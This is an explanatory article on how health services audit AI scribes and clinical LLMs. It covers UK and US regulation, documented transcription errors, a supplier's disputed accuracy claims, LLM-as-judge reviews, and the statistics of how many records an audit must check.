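Doctors increasingly use ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note or letter. NHS England first published national guidance on them in April 2025. The third version, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, tells organisations to appoint a safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents, train staff and make sure users approve each output before acting on it.

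It also calls for regular audits of notes, and for the organisation to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, which has an interest in a low error count. The guidance warns of automation bias and of worse performance with some accents and speech disorders, but it does not say how many notes to audit or how long a clinician should spend on each one. A national registry lists suppliers, but they certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

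In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decided that many scribes are not medical devices. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a product falls outside device law if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. It becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself. Marketing can also make it a device, as in one MHRA example where the maker of an ordinary summarising scribe claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

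Like the American exemption for decision support, the MHRA's depends on a product's intended use, not on evidence that clinicians catch its errors. The Royal College of Physicians objects that regulators may treat similar products differently because they are marketed differently, and that the decision puts responsibility on individual clinicians and trusts. The MHRA's distinction is reasonable for a plain transcript but harder to defend for a summary, because the next doctor may base treatment on what it includes or leaves out.

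A month later, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England published examples of such errors. In one, a scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result of "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The patient was left believing they had the damage. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes are in use in England and that patients are often the ones who notice mistakes.

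Stanciuc writes that there is no England-wide oversight of these tools. The two safety standards technically apply to all of them, but the standards give patients little protection because nobody enforces them.

Healthwatch's examples do not show how common the errors are, but *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an online survey of 1,003 British GPs in August 2025, gives a rough idea. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 45 (32%) reported errors often or always, including 20 (14%) who reported errors with significant to critical implications. Yet 78 of the 141 considered the scribe's notes better than standard ones, which is possible because a fuller note can also contain a dangerous mistake. The survey covers only errors that GPs noticed and remembered, so it cannot show how many they signed off.

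On the day of the MHRA's decision, the agency and NHS England wrote to hospital trusts and regional health boards. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), tells boards to consider automation bias, monitor risks and get contractual rights to audit compliance and deal with problems, including when the supplier updates its AI model. Without those rights, a hospital might not learn that the model had changed.

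### American hospitals and the Pieces settlement

No American law requires every hospital to keep a safety case of this kind. The closest equivalent is voluntary guidance published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals assess AI for risk and bias, monitor its quality after launch and report safety events confidentially. It also recommends steps on governance, privacy and training. When the guidance was published, hospitals did not have to follow it to keep their accreditation.

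Many hospitals test AI on their own patients, but far from all. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2025 that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, according to a 2023 survey. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy using data from their own health system, and 44% for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to run these evaluations, which suggests that poorer hospitals rely more on suppliers' claims. The survey mostly covered models that predict risk, not LLMs that write notes, and a hospital could answer yes after one small test.

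Suppliers' accuracy figures can be hard to interpret even when they look precise. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold generative AI that summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, the company agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses, and either to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure or to have an independent auditor support it. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

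The settlement came under consumer protection law. It may discourage exaggerated claims, but it does not require a hospital to test the product. Even an accurate figure from one hospital may not hold in another.

### Every problem noticed, fewer than half handled correctly

An accuracy figure also depends on what the auditor counts as correct. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested an LLM on the records of 277 patients in Cheshire and Merseyside. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, looked for problems with each patient's medicines and proposed what to do. An experienced clinician then judged the results at successive levels:

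| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| If the patient had a problem, did the system flag one? | 100% (95% confidence interval 98.2–100%) |
| If the patient had no problem, did it flag none? | 83.1% (72.7–90.1%) |
| Did it get all issues and interventions right? | 46.9% of patients (41.1–52.8%) |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the first figure, but a GP who relied on it would receive a wrong or incomplete answer for more than half of these patients. The last figure also appears to include patients the system correctly cleared. If so, the system handled everything correctly for only about a third of the patients who had a problem.

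The system most often failed by applying standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, expressing too much confidence when the record was unclear, or misunderstanding how the NHS delivers care. These contextual failures outnumbered factual errors by six to one, so an auditor who only checked the model's statements against a drug reference would miss most of the failures.

The researchers also found that the codes recorded for past medication reviews could not replace a clinician's judgement about which patients had a problem. Doctors changed a patient's medicines within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding an issue and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. An automatic audit that treated these codes as correct would therefore have measured almost nothing.

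The researchers chose many patients with complex needs, so 46.9% is not an estimate for a typical practice list. Only one clinician reviewed the records, and could see the system's answers, which may have influenced the judgement. The records contained no free-text notes, where a doctor might have explained an unusual prescription. Since nobody acted on the advice, the study cannot show how many of the errors a GP would have stopped.

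### What each kind of audit misses

Random review of records is the best starting point because it includes visits where nobody suspected a problem. The auditor has to compare the AI's output with its source, such as a recording, a hospital letter or a laboratory result. An auditor who read only the finished note would not notice that "null" had disappeared. Even with the source, an auditor cannot find a symptom that nobody asked about, and has to follow up to learn what happened to the patient. Reviewers also disagree, so it helps to have two of them judge some of the same records. It also helps if reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's.

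A clinic should review overrides, accepted advice and visits with no alert. Reviewing only overrides can save time, and it helps find irritating or irrelevant alerts and clinicians who dismiss good ones, but it misses every case in which the clinician accepted bad advice. In the Nairobi record audit, those cases included most of the harmful recommendations.

Incident reports will not fill that last gap, because harm from a missing alert looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, as would harm from a wrong green tick in Nairobi. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of taking the absence of an AI alert as a sign that the patient is safe. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

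Planting errors on purpose tests whether reviewers catch them. Utah could do this by adding invented cases to its doctors' queue. Airport security services already project images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. A practice could put a false diagnosis in the summary of an invented patient and see whether it reaches the record. It should check the saved record as well as asking whether the reviewer spotted the error, because the London summariser spotted an error that was saved anyway. The test needs a separate set of dummy records so that no false entry can reach a real patient.

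Staff may be more careful when they know errors have been planted, and obvious planted errors will inflate their scores. Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors scores 70%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. That range is too wide to rank individual staff, but combining results across a practice could show whether its review process works.

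Before launch, a hospital can run the software in shadow mode, where nobody sees its advice, as Penda did for its comparison group. The hospital can then measure how often the AI is wrong on local patients and how many alerts it would produce, without misleading anyone. It cannot measure automation bias this way, because clinicians have no advice to follow. The hospital must also decide in advance who will look at urgent warnings. Penda had no such arrangement for the young adult with chest pain who died.

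A new model version needs its own test. The hospital can keep a few hundred old cases with agreed answers, run both versions on them and have clinicians examine the cases where the outputs differ. LLMs can give different answers to the same input, so the hospital should run each case several times. The retest covers only the kinds of patients in the old cases. It also can't show how staff will react if the new version writes longer notes or sounds more confident.

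### LLMs as first-pass reviewers

All of these methods are limited by how much time clinicians have, so researchers have tried using LLMs to check other LLMs. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges often agreed moderately to strongly with experts where researchers compared the two, though agreement varied greatly between tasks. The judges can also favour longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or text from related models.

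Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. Across the 49 studies they reviewed, agreement scores were 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but as low as 0.47 for complex reasoning, where doctors also disagree with each other. Thirteen studies used no human experts, and 36 did not test the judging model for bias. None tested whether the model's ratings stayed stable over time.

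They worry most that the judge and the system it checks may share gaps in knowledge. If both misread an abbreviation, as GPT-4o did in Nairobi, the judge will pass the error. Using judges from different model families, as the Lahore traffic light does, may not prevent this. A judge that sees only the finished summary also has the same limitation as a human who sees only the summary.

LLM judges are more useful for choosing which records a clinician should read first than for ruling out problems in the rest. A hospital can measure what the judges miss by having clinicians also read a random sample of the records they passed.

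### How many clean records are enough

The limit of about 3 in n that applied to serious harm in the Nairobi trial also applies to an audit. If harmful errors occur in a share p of records, the chance that n randomly chosen records contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at the usual 95% level:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At five minutes a record, the staff time grows quickly:

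| Records with no harm found | Upper limit on the harm rate | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 8.3 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 25,000 hours |

At five minutes each, reviewing 100 records takes one person a long working day. Even if all 100 are clean, the rate of harmful errors could still be as high as three in every 100 visits. At that rate, a clinic with 80 patients a day could have two or three harmful errors daily. Reviewing 3,000 records would occupy one person for nearly seven weeks. The last row gives the number of clean records needed to support the rate Pieces advertised, one in 100,000. Reviewing that many would take one person about 15 years.

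Finding even one harmful error raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, or 4.7% with 100 records. The limit also rises if the auditors miss some errors. If they recognise only half of the harmful ones, 3,000 apparently clean records are consistent with a rate of up to 0.2%, twice the figure in the table. Five minutes may be too short to compare a note with a whole recording, so the audit could take longer than estimated.

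An LLM judge can reduce the review work, but it gives the hospital good information only about the errors it can recognise. In a hospital with 10,000 AI-written notes a month, for example, the judge might flag 500. Clinicians would read those and 300 of the other 9,500, which would take 67 hours instead of the 833 needed to read every note. But even if they found no harmful errors in those 300, up to 1% of the unflagged notes, or about 95 a month, could still be harmful.

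A small practice cannot spend 250 hours on an audit, and would have to repeat it after a major model change. But 60 practices that use the same software could each review 50 randomly chosen records in just over four hours and combine the results. If none of the 3,000 records showed harm, they could estimate that the group's average harm rate was below about 0.1%. A practice with unusual patients or careless review might still have a much higher rate, since its 50 clean records would rule out only rates above about 6%.
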